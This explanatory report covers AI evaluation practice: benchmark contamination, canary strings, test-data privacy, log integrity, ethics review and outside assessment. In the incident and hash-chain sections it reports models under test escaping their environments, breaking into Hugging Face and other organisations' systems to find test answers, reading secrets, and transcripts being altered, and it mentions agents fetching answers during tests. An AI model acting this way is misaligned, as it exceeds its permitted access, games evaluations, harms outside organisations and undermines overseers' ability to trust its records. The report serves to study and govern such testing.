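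OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete repair passes. Engineers found this fault in 9.4% of tasks and AI agents in only 4.1%, so a company that relied on agents alone to check its test would have missed many of these cases.

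### How much a leak adds to a score

Test items can contaminate a model's training data without anyone cheating. SWE-bench's problems, for example, come from public code that many companies train on. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem text, and Google's model gave details of a solution when given only the problem's ID number.

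This shows that the models had seen some items, but not how much that helped them. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by leaking answers deliberately. Singh wrote 2,048 new four-option programming tasks, with each correct answer depending on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task. One copy of each model trained on the facts for half the tasks and a second copy trained on the rest, so Singh could compare a copy that had seen the answer with one that hadn't. The copies without the answer scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. It still added 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded the tasks, so paraphrasing a leaked test doesn't remove the advantage.

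The training data repeated each fact many times, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much a leak raised any published score. But even a small leak may have an effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on web text containing copies of a maths test. With a single copy, a model's prediction error fell below the estimated minimum for training on clean text.

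Leaks may matter less for rankings than for scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models' results on original and paraphrased questions. The two rankings were almost identical, and no model moved more than three places. The models date from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 period, and companies may now differ more in how they filter training data. Even if the finding still holds, it is reassuring only when choosing the best of several models. The chat developer's version has to stay under a fixed 2% limit, and a leak that makes every model look better could let a bad version pass.

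Xiao and Cheng also tried their method on models they knew had been trained on test questions. It detected about three-quarters of those trained on the original wording in the standard setup, but none of those trained on paraphrases, because these models had memorised the paraphrases. Comparing the results with those on newly written questions revealed the leak.

### What a held-out set leaves open

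A held-out set blocks only one of the five routes that Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe:

| Route | Example | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, perhaps reworded, is in the training data | Keep the items private |
| Derivative | The model has read the published case report behind a diagnosis question | Track sources, and write items that combine several |
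| Temporal | The model is asked to predict an event that its training data already report | Ask about events that were unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The item is new, but the model knows the template | Change names and numbers, and compare the scores |
| Acquired | An agent finds the answer online or in a file during the test | Isolate the test and read transcripts |

Prior knowledge is contamination only if it undermines the claim the score is meant to support. A chatbot trained on a medical reference book should give better advice, and its developer would want the score to reflect that. The same training would spoil a test of whether a model can reason its way to an unfamiliar diagnosis.

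Acquisition happens during a particular run, so a benchmark's publisher can't rule it out for everyone who uses the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues had two people code 41 model reports and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the other disclosure rates are rough. The proposed disclosure form allows "unknown", which is often the only honest answer when the tester can't inspect a model's training data.

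### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's makers put in their files so that AI companies can find those files and remove them before training. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea in 2022. The string works only if companies filter for it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a forum post, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduce one, and Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter for them. Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. This catches copies that have lost the string but may miss documents that describe a question without quoting it, so a company could use both methods.

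A model that reproduces a canary string has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though the document may be a blog post about the benchmark. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, tries to distinguish ordinary contamination from a leak of its private items. It puts the same string in its public files and in every private item. If a model reproduces the string although its developers never had access to the public files, the paper infers that the private items leaked. A developer could rarely prove that it never collected a public file, so separate strings for the public and private items would work better.

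The makers also look for near matches, using this measure:

similarity = 1 − (number of character changes needed / length)

The benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens make up 22 of the string's 28 characters. A model that guessed those and got all six random characters wrong would still score 1 − 6/28 = 0.79. A longer random part would make a near match more convincing.

If a model fails to reproduce the canary string, this is only weak evidence that the test didn't leak. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that memorisation depends heavily on how a canary is embedded in the text. A model may also remember a string it saw a few times late in training better than one it saw much more often earlier.

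### Exploratory, tuning and final sets

Evaluators can also contaminate a test themselves by adjusting prompts until the score improves on the items they will report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests dividing the items into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things by hand
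- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only.

These proportions would be a poor choice for the chat developer. With 2,500 final conversations and a failure rate of 2.5%, the 95% range would run from 1.9% to 3.1% even if the grader made no mistakes. With 9,500, the range would narrow to between 2.2% and 2.8%. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more, so the developer could reasonably tune on 500 conversations and keep the rest for the final measurement.

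All of one user's conversations should go in the same data split, because people ask similar things repeatedly. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines a related problem, in which training on duplicates of some items improves performance on other items from the same benchmark.

### NIST's tests on blind data

An outside organisation can hold the test items so that no developer sees them. NIST launched a programme that does this, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. A hospital with records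 it can't publish could find out how leading models handle them without building its own testing system.

Developers submit models instead of receiving the test data, which avoids a common weakness of private tests. When a tester sends questions to a developer's servers, the developer gets a copy, and the test stays private only if the developer doesn't log or reuse them.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) started with three tests, covering quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data. NIST plans four phases and eventually hundreds of tests, but has set no dates for the later phases. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to take part. NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified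 information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

### Hazardous test sets

Some test items have to stay private because they are dangerous. Suppose a third-party evaluator tests a chat model with 200 requests for help making poisons, and some of the replies are accurate. Publishing the transcripts would give readers the recipes and the prompts that extract them.

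Canada's AI safety institute, in the post published by ISED, recommends sharing different information with different audiences. The public would get the number of requests, how the evaluator wrote and validated them, the failure rate and perhaps some harmless synthetic examples. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could receive the requests themselves after careful vetting, if they need them for a legitimate purpose. The model's developer would get the successful prompts and the replies, because it needs them to fix the model's weaknesses.

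Members of the public can't tell from the substitute information whether the 200 requests were realistic or far too easy to refuse. Someone with vetted access can check this and publish an opinion without publishing the requests.

### Tests whose output is a crime

Some test outputs are illegal to produce, even if access to them is restricted. Testing whether a model will generate child sexual abuse images requires trying to generate one, and a successful attempt creates an illegal image. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that UK law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk. As a result, they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix worked.

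The UK's solution is to authorise particular testers. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. Hanson's amendments extended the plan to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children, so the plan matters to developers of text chatbots as well as image generators. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The government promised "rigorous conditions" in the House of Lords, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

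The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a power to permit testing. A company that runs such a test without authorisation can't rely on the defence. The regulations also need to cover storage, because an automated test saves its outputs. According to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, an earlier version of the power already included keeping information in connection with a test.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick, the ban includes systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. Developers therefore need to know whether their safeguards work, but national law determines whether they may test them by trying to generate such material. The ban on child abuse material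 is subject to a "without right" defence, which may protect testers in some member states.

### One user's conversation

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks the chatbot whether a painkiller is safe with her epilepsy medicine, and mentions her employer and her daughter's name. The developer wants to use the conversation in its test. About 6,000 of the test's 10,000 items come from real users' conversations.

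Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the developer needs a legal basis for using her data, and testing future models is a different purpose from answering her question. It could ask for her consent, or claim a legitimate interest in making its product safe, which it would have to weigh against her interests. Her epilepsy is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so the developer also needs a specific exception such as explicit consent. A clear opt-in is probably the safest choice for a test of health advice. But people who opt in may ask different questions from those who don't, so the measured failure rate might not apply to everyone.

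Next, the developer should remove whatever the test doesn't need, such as her employer, account number and daughter's name. The epilepsy, medicines and doses should stay because they affect what a good answer is. Replacing names with invented ones is better than leaving blanks, which might reveal to the model that it is in a test. The developer could also rewrite the whole conversation, which protects her better but loses some of the realism that made it useful.

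Software that removes identifying details will miss some. If each conversation contains five such details and the software has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, or nearly 580 of the 6,000 conversations. The developer should therefore measure the failure rate per conversation by having people read a random sample after cleaning. If they read 300 and find no remaining details, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 60 conversations.

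Removing every name may not hide who someone is. In 2006 AOL published the web searches of about 650,000 users under numbers instead of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. A rare illness, a small town and an unusual job can identify a person in the same way. A conversation without names is still personal data under the GDPR if the developer can connect it to a person.

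Only people who label replies or investigate failures should have access to the conversations, and the system should log each time someone opens one. If another company runs the AI grader, a weekly test sends it the woman's conversation 52 times a year. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that the choice of provider affects data retention. The contract should require prompt deletion and forbid training on the conversations, which would protect the test as well as her privacy. *Unmasking the Secret Code* cites studies in which models reproduced personal information from their training data.

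Finally, the developer should give every real conversation an expiry date when it enters the test set. With a limit of 12 months, about 500 of the 6,000 would expire each month, and replacing them would also keep the test current. If a version does much better on old conversations than on new ones, either the developer has overfitted to the old ones or its users have started asking harder questions.

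### Sensitive data in bias tests

The developer may also want to know whether its model gives worse advice to people of a particular religion or ethnic group. This requires knowing who belongs to the group, information the GDPR restricts as tightly as health data. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extended the exception to other AI systems and models, according to Orrick.

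A developer may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary, so it first has to consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. It also has to replace direct identifiers with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data in good time. The chat developer could start by giving the model the same invented conversations under different names. Real data might be justified if the developer suspected a problem that invented conversations couldn't reproduce, such as the model misunderstanding how members of a community describe their symptoms.

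The exception permits bias tests but doesn't require them. It probably doesn't cover the developer's main test, which uses health conversations to find harmful advice rather than bias, so the woman's explicit consent still matters.

### How long to keep logs

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't suggest how long evaluators should keep the full logs it recommends. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would be too short for many test logs. A company that deleted transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence of the January 2026 break-in before August, when Anthropic found it.

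Storage is rarely a good reason to delete chat logs. At 10 kilobytes each, 520,000 graded conversations a year would take up about 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a better reason, so retention should depend mainly on whether a log contains personal data. The chat developer might use this schedule:

| What | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, verdicts, versions and settings | As long as anyone relies on the result | They show how the developer reached its decision and needn't identify anyone |
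| Transcripts based on invented conversations | Two years after the model's withdrawal | Staff may discover a grader error or receive a complaint late |
| Transcripts based on real conversations | 12 months, or less if the user asks | Staff have time to check the result without keeping personal data indefinitely |
| Human-labelled replies for checking new graders | As long as the developer compares old and new scores | Use invented conversations, or get consent for long storage |

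Logs of agents should include their actions and network connections, and the two-year period would suit them better than six months.

### Making changes to logs visible

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. The developer can calculate a hash for each transcript and link the hashes in a chain:

link for transcript n = hash of (link for transcript n − 1, hash of transcript n)

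If someone later alters transcript 4,000 of 10,000, its link and every link after it will change. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the developer should send the last link to an outsider as soon as the run ends. An auditor can then recalculate the chain and check that its last link matches the one the outsider received.

A hash chain can't show that a transcript was accurate when the software saved it, and the tested system may be able to interfere before then. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Angulo and colleagues cite an independent investigation that found altered transcripts. Logging software should therefore run outside the test environment, where the tested model can't write to its files. Investigators can compare the transcripts with a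 separate record of network traffic.

### When a user asks for deletion

Suppose the woman in Lyon withdraws her consent after her conversation has been used in 30 weekly tests. The developer has to find the original, 30 transcripts, 30 copies of the grader's input and any copies held by suppliers. It can do this only if it has kept a key that links her account to the item number. The key should be kept in a separate system that the people running the tests can't access.

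The right to deletion has exceptions, for instance when a law requires the developer to keep the data or the developer needs them for a legal claim. An auditor's possible future interest in a conversation is a much weaker reason to keep it. The developer should normally delete the text and the user's entry in the key, but keep the item number, the verdicts and the hash. The chain still works because it depends on the transcript's hash, not its text. The developer should mix a secret random number into each transcript's hash when creating it, and delete that number along with the text, so that nobody can test guesses about what the user wrote against the hash. A dated note of the deletion lets an auditor tell a deleted transcript from a missing one.

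Keeping the verdicts preserves the original result when users have their conversations deleted. Staff confirmed 205 failures in version 37's 10,000 replies, which put it over the 2% limit. Suppose 300 users ask for deletion and their conversations account for 30 of the failures, perhaps because people who got bad advice are more likely to leave. Recalculating from the remaining transcripts would give 175 failures in 9,700, or 1.8%, and the version would seem to pass. Even with the verdicts kept, the next version would face an easier test, so the developer should replace the deleted conversations with new ones on similar topics from users of similar ages.

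After deletion, nobody can check whether the grader judged her conversation correctly, so any audit that needs the text has to happen within the 12 months. Even then, some conversations will already be gone. An auditor working years later can check the arithmetic and the invented conversations, but has to rely on earlier checks for the rest.

### How much of the test to publish

If the developer publishes its test items, outsiders can spot wrong labels and missing topics, but other companies, or the developer's own training team, may train on the items. Keeping the test private avoids this, but errors can go unnoticed for years because few people look for them. ISED recommends openness by default, but advises against publishing a benchmark in full. How much to hold back is an open question, though the institute thinks it has to be a large proportion, because developers can use released items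 to generate similar ones for training.

The developer could publish 500 of its invented conversations with the rubric and keep the rest private as a control. Suppose a model fails on 2.5% of the private conversations but on only six of the 500 public ones (1.2%). If the two groups are equally difficult, a result that low would occur by chance about once in 30 tests, so the developer should suspect a leak. A smaller gap would be hard to distinguish from chance because failures are rare.

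When the developer retires a set of invented conversations, it can publish the full set with its labels and any replies that contain nothing dangerous. Outsiders could then check the evidence behind past releases, though too late to influence them. Real conversations should stay private even then, because users agreed only to their use in testing.

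## Ethical review when the test has no human participants

Data protection law gives the woman in Lyon some control over her own conversation, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether the developer's test is acceptable as a whole. Universities and hospitals have research ethics boards for such decisions, but the boards exist to protect research participants, and most automated assessments have none.

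### How research ethics boards work

American boards follow three principles set out in the Belmont Report of 1979. Congress had ordered the work in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors in Alabama had left hundreds of Black men's syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that researchers protect those who can't. Beneficence means that researchers keep risks low and justify them by the expected benefits. Justice concerns who bears the risks, so researchers shouldn't recruit prisoners or poor people merely because they are easy to find.

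Since 1991 many federal agencies have shared one set of regulations based on these principles, known as the Common Rule. It applies to a project that meets three conditions:

- The project is research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.
- It has a human subject. This is a living person about whom researchers gather information by interacting with them or intervening in their life, or whose identifiable private information researchers use.
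- A participating federal agency conducts or funds it, though many universities apply the same standard to all their research.

Such a project may need approval from an institutional review board of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board can require changes, refuse approval, or suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

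The amount of review depends on the risk. Some low-risk work, such as most anonymous surveys of adults, is exempt. One experienced board member can approve certain studies through expedited review if they involve minimal risk, which means no more risk than people encounter in daily life or a routine medical examination. The full board reviews the rest. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy.

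### How automation removes the trigger

The chat developer's weekly test probably meets none of the three conditions. It is a product check, it gathers information about a model, and the company pays for it. The people who wrote the 6,000 real conversations could count as human subjects, unless the developer has removed enough detail that its staff can't readily identify them.

Academic testers reach the same result. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks authors in its checklist whether a review board approved any research with human subjects. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent to study how to spend a limited testing budget. They answered "not applicable" because an AI model played the customer in every trial. If volunteers had played the customers, a university would at least have had to decide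 whether the study was exempt from review. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared ways of training one model to write prompts that make another produce toxic text. They also answered "not applicable" because the red teaming was automated.

Both answers are correct, and using a simulator is often kinder than asking volunteers to sit through hundreds of abusive chats. But the checklist leaves its other ethical questions to the authors' judgement. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledged that scoring how much each failure matters involves a value judgement. Zheng and colleagues published their code and judged that it carried no high risk of misuse, because the methods were already public. They may well be right, and they called for continuing ethical oversight, but the checklist didn't require anyone outside the team to approve the work before it began.

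### Who can still be harmed

A test without participants can harm at least four groups:

- people whose conversations or records become test items
- outsiders whose computer systems an AI agent reaches during a test
- workers who write, read or label disturbing material
- users who rely on a model that passed when it should have failed.

Workers are easy to overlook because they appear in the project as staff. Labellers usually aren't human subjects, since the developer is gathering information about the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) warns that dealing with harmful content and thinking like an attacker can cause psychological harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 22 people who design or use red-teaming datasets, cites earlier research which found that workers who curate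 the prompts must make judgement calls without clear guidance or support.

Automation means that people read fewer transcripts, but more of the ones they read contain harmful content. If the chat developer's staff read 400 random replies, about ten would contain harmful advice. Of the 400 replies that the grader flagged, 205 did. In a test about self-harm or abuse, staff who review flagged replies therefore spend much more of their day reading distressing material, and the share rises as the grader gets more accurate.

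The largest group is probably the users. Suppose the chatbot sends a million replies a week, and a grader's errors hide a failure rate of 3% when the limit is 2%. Users then receive 10,000 more harmful replies a week than the limit permits. An ethics board that reviewed the test might still not consider this harm, since it could class it as a long-range effect of applying the results.

### The Zurich experiment

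Review can also fail when a study clearly involves people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. People post an opinion there and award a "delta" to any reply that changes it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members, so the forum's members were in effect grading the AI without knowing it. Some comments were written as first-person accounts by invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

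A faculty ethics commission reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the commission called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. But the commission's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead. The forum's moderators complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again.

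The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. They argued that earlier disclosure would have spoiled it, that the question mattered to society, and that they had read every comment before posting it. After an outcry in April 2025, they decided not to publish the results, and the university promised stricter reviews.

The researchers' argument about disclosure has some merit, because people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently. But OpenAI had already tested persuasion with posts from the same forum by having its models write replies in private and showing them to human evaluators. This method is less realistic, but it deceives nobody on the forum. The Zurich commission had seen the main problems in advance, but it had no power to make approval depend on solving them, and no rule required a fresh decision when the method changed.

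### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to find the limit of their abilities (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed accounts on four other services and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

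The break-ins that Anthropic found in its logs had a simpler cause. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. In one test, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers, and the model then entered a security company's systems. In a third case, a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and took control of another organisation's application. Only this last model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

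Anthropic later reported that one partner had built all the tests involved, including the one that led to the fourth incident. According to Axios, Meta has disclosed that its models also hacked real systems during testing, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported an incident in its own testing of an Anthropic model.

A board using the Common Rule's definition would have had no reason to examine any of these tests. A broader review could have helped with Anthropic's, because even a reviewer with no technical training could have asked both companies how they knew the network was closed, and the answers might have exposed their misunderstanding. Anthropic lists live monitoring and checks of every internet route before testing among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

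OpenAI's case is harder. Its models used a previously unknown flaw, so the company could have assured a reviewer in good faith that the environment was sealed. A reviewer would have done better to ask who was watching the run, what would make them stop it, and what the models could damage if they got out. If Axios is right about the warning signs, a reviewer with the power to suspend the tests would also have had a reason to do so.

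### Whether the EU's AI Act covers these tests

The AI Act contains two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Legislators wanted to avoid undermining research, including research aimed at a product, according to the passage published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

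Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the EU AI Act applies when an agent escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission won't enforce the law in the testing phase, but that the law applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views and adds that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

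The official's distinction is sensible as policy, because people outside a laboratory bear the harm whether or not the company meant to release anything. It is harder to find in the Act's wording, because the Act applies according to the stage a model has reached, not where its effects occur. The exemption for pre-release testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and neither company planned to attack real organisations.

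The Commission may have a better argument if a model was already on sale. OpenAI describes one of its models as pre-release but doesn't describe the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, that way, which suggests that Sol was already available. If so, Scannell's argument fits the pre-release model much better than Sol. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis from Apollo Research, would narrow the exemptions further. It argues that a company can bring a system under the Act by using it internally, and that the scientific exemption arguably covers only models trained and deployed exclusively for research. But experiments before any deployment stay outside the Act, and Apollo Research acknowledges some uncertainty about how the rules apply to general-purpose models used internally.

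According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, began sending formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices.

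On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Even if the Commission wins, the ruling would establish that a company is liable after an escape, but would not require anyone to approve the next test before it starts.

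### Reviews with a broader trigger

Computer scientists faced a similar gap in the 2000s, when they began studying networks of hijacked computers. The computers' owners weren't subjects in the usual sense, but a careless experiment could damage their machines. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the Belmont principles to such research and added respect for law and the public interest. The report recommends that researchers identify everyone their work could affect, including the owners of networks and computers, and plan how to limit any damage. That recommendation would have covered every organisation the agents reached in 2026. But the report is guidance, so it is binding only if an institution adopts it.

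Stanford University enforces a broader review by withholding grant money until the review is complete. Researchers applying to participating grant programmes must describe their project's risks to society and commit to ways of reducing them, then discuss their statement with an interdisciplinary faculty panel. A 2021 report by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on the first year of this Ethics and Society Review covered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the choice of people to involve, potential misuse, and who was represented in the data.

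Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. Only about two dozen people answered, so the 95% range for the first figure is wide, from 37% to 77%. The results show that researchers will tolerate such a review and that it may change some plans, but not that it prevented harm, which would be much harder to measure.

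OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and another before release. It requires a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. This process fits a company's work better than a grant review does. However, the July breach happened during a test, so a review that applies only when a model moves to the next stage could come too late. Canada's impact levels have a similar gap because they apply when a department automates decisions about people.

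| Model of review | What triggers it | Who reviews | What the reviewer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional review board | Research on human subjects | A board with at least one outsider | Approval, including during the study |
| Menlo Report | Computing research that could harm anyone | Researchers, or a board that adopts the guidance | Nothing by itself |
| Stanford's review | An application to a participating grant programme | Faculty from several disciplines | Funding |
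| Canada's impact levels | An automated decision about people | The department, with outside experts at higher levels | Permission to operate, at higher levels |
| OpenAI's review | A model's move to staff use or release | The company | The next stage |

The chat developer would benefit from combining the Menlo Report's broad view of who can be harmed with an ethics board's power to refuse or suspend a test.

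### Tiers for the chat developer

Most of the developer's weekly tests differ only in the version of the model, so one approval can cover them all. The developer could use three tiers:

| Tier | What it covers | Who decides | How long approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class approval | The weekly test of 10,000 conversations, with one reply each, no tools and agreed data rules | A panel of five, including someone from outside the company | 12 months, unless a condition changes |
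| Short review | A new source of conversations, a new supplier that sees them, or a topic likely to distress labellers | Two panel members, within two working days | Until the class approval expires |
| Full review | Agents that could affect outside systems, tests on people who don't know about them, or tests that could produce hazardous or illegal material | The full panel | One planned series of runs |

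For the class approval, the panel would decide which conversations the developer may use, how many hours a week a labeller may spend on disturbing replies, and how many transcripts people must read before a release. Labellers should be able to refuse a topic without giving a reason. A named employee would confirm each week that these conditions still hold. The panel could check a few weeks at random, since people soon sign these confirmations without looking.

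Suppose the developer now gives its chatbot tools for ordering repeat prescriptions and wants to test it on an imitation pharmacy. The test should still need a full review, even though the pharmacy is fake and staff believe the network is closed. Anthropic also believed that its tests had no internet access. The tier should depend on what the system could do if the containment failed, and the panel can then judge the containment itself. Canada's scheme lets a department lower its impact level by claiming enough safeguards, and the developer shouldn't copy that feature.

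Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's scoring rule is a useful model for this. They gave each airline task a score before any trial, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action, and never changed it because of the results. Under the same rule, an order to a pharmacy would get a high score even if the agent had never made a mistake.

The panel also has to decide in advance who can stop a run. For the pharmacy test, software outside the agent's control should cut the connection as soon as the agent contacts an address that isn't on the approved list. Anyone watching the run should be able to stop it without asking a manager, and the release manager shouldn't be able to overrule them. Only the panel should be able to restart it. The plan should name the person who will tell affected outsiders and give a deadline for telling them. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday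 and notified the organisations the following Monday, which might be too slow if an agent had placed real orders for medicine.

Stopping the run matters less in the weekly chat test, because the replies aren't sent to anyone outside the test. A labeller in that test who finds a reply that could kill someone should be able to hold the release until a panel member has looked at the reply.

### Delay and expertise

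Researchers often complain that ethics boards are slow, and in AI testing a delay can cause harm. If users report that a chatbot is recommending overdoses, the developer should start testing the same day. The class approval would allow this, provided the test used the usual data and no tools. An urgent test in the highest tier is harder to accommodate. Two panel members could approve a single run, with someone monitoring it throughout, and the full panel could review it the next day.

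Routine review takes a modest amount of time. Suppose a full review takes five people four hours each and a short one takes two people two hours each. One class approval, ten short reviews and three full ones would take 120 hours a year, while sending all 52 weekly tests to the full panel would take 1,040. Skipping review doesn't necessarily save time, because problems found later can also cause delays. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found evidence of internet access, and OpenAI accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls after its breach. No one can say whether a review would have prevented either interruption.

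A panel could also ask whether a test needs to be so large. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's replays, a method that favoured serious failures found, in 50 trials, 86% of the impact-weighted failures that could have been found with perfect foresight. Spreading 50 trials evenly found 25%. Favouring serious failures gives a poorer estimate of how often minor ones occur, so the method would suit a first look at a risky agent better than a release test with a fixed limit.

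The objection that review boards lack the expertise is partly right. University board members typically know about clinical trials or interviews, and few could inspect a test network. The Common Rule allows boards to invite specialists, who can advise but not vote. The chat developer's panel would need a security engineer and a clinician, neither of whom should work on the test. The developer may struggle to find an engineer who understands agents and doesn't depend on an AI company for income. If it appoints its own employee, it would have to protect that person's pay and position when they refuse to approve a test.

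More technical knowledge wouldn't have fixed the Zurich review, and no panel could be expected to find a flaw that the software's makers had missed. But a panel can ask for evidence that someone competent has tried to break the containment, and refuse to proceed without it. The agent shouldn't run until someone on the panel can judge whether that evidence is good.

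## Independent checks on evaluators and their records

The chatbot's developer wrote its own record, employs the people who labelled the chatbot's replies, and appointed the panel that approves its tests. A hospital considering buying the chatbot has only the developer's word for all of this, even if it has no reason to doubt it. An outside assessor can check some of it on the hospital's behalf, but only what the developer lets it see, and how frankly it can report depends on who pays it and who may edit its findings.

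### What an assessor can verify

Suppose the developer publishes a report that version 38 passed. The grader flagged 317 of the 10,000 replies. Staff confirmed 120 of these as failures and dismissed the other 197 as false alarms. Since the grader catches about 80% of bad replies, the developer estimates 120 / 0.80 = 150 failures, or 1.5% of the replies.

An assessor with only the published report can redo this calculation and notice missing entries, such as the grader's version, but can't tell whether staff had good reasons for dismissing 197 flags.

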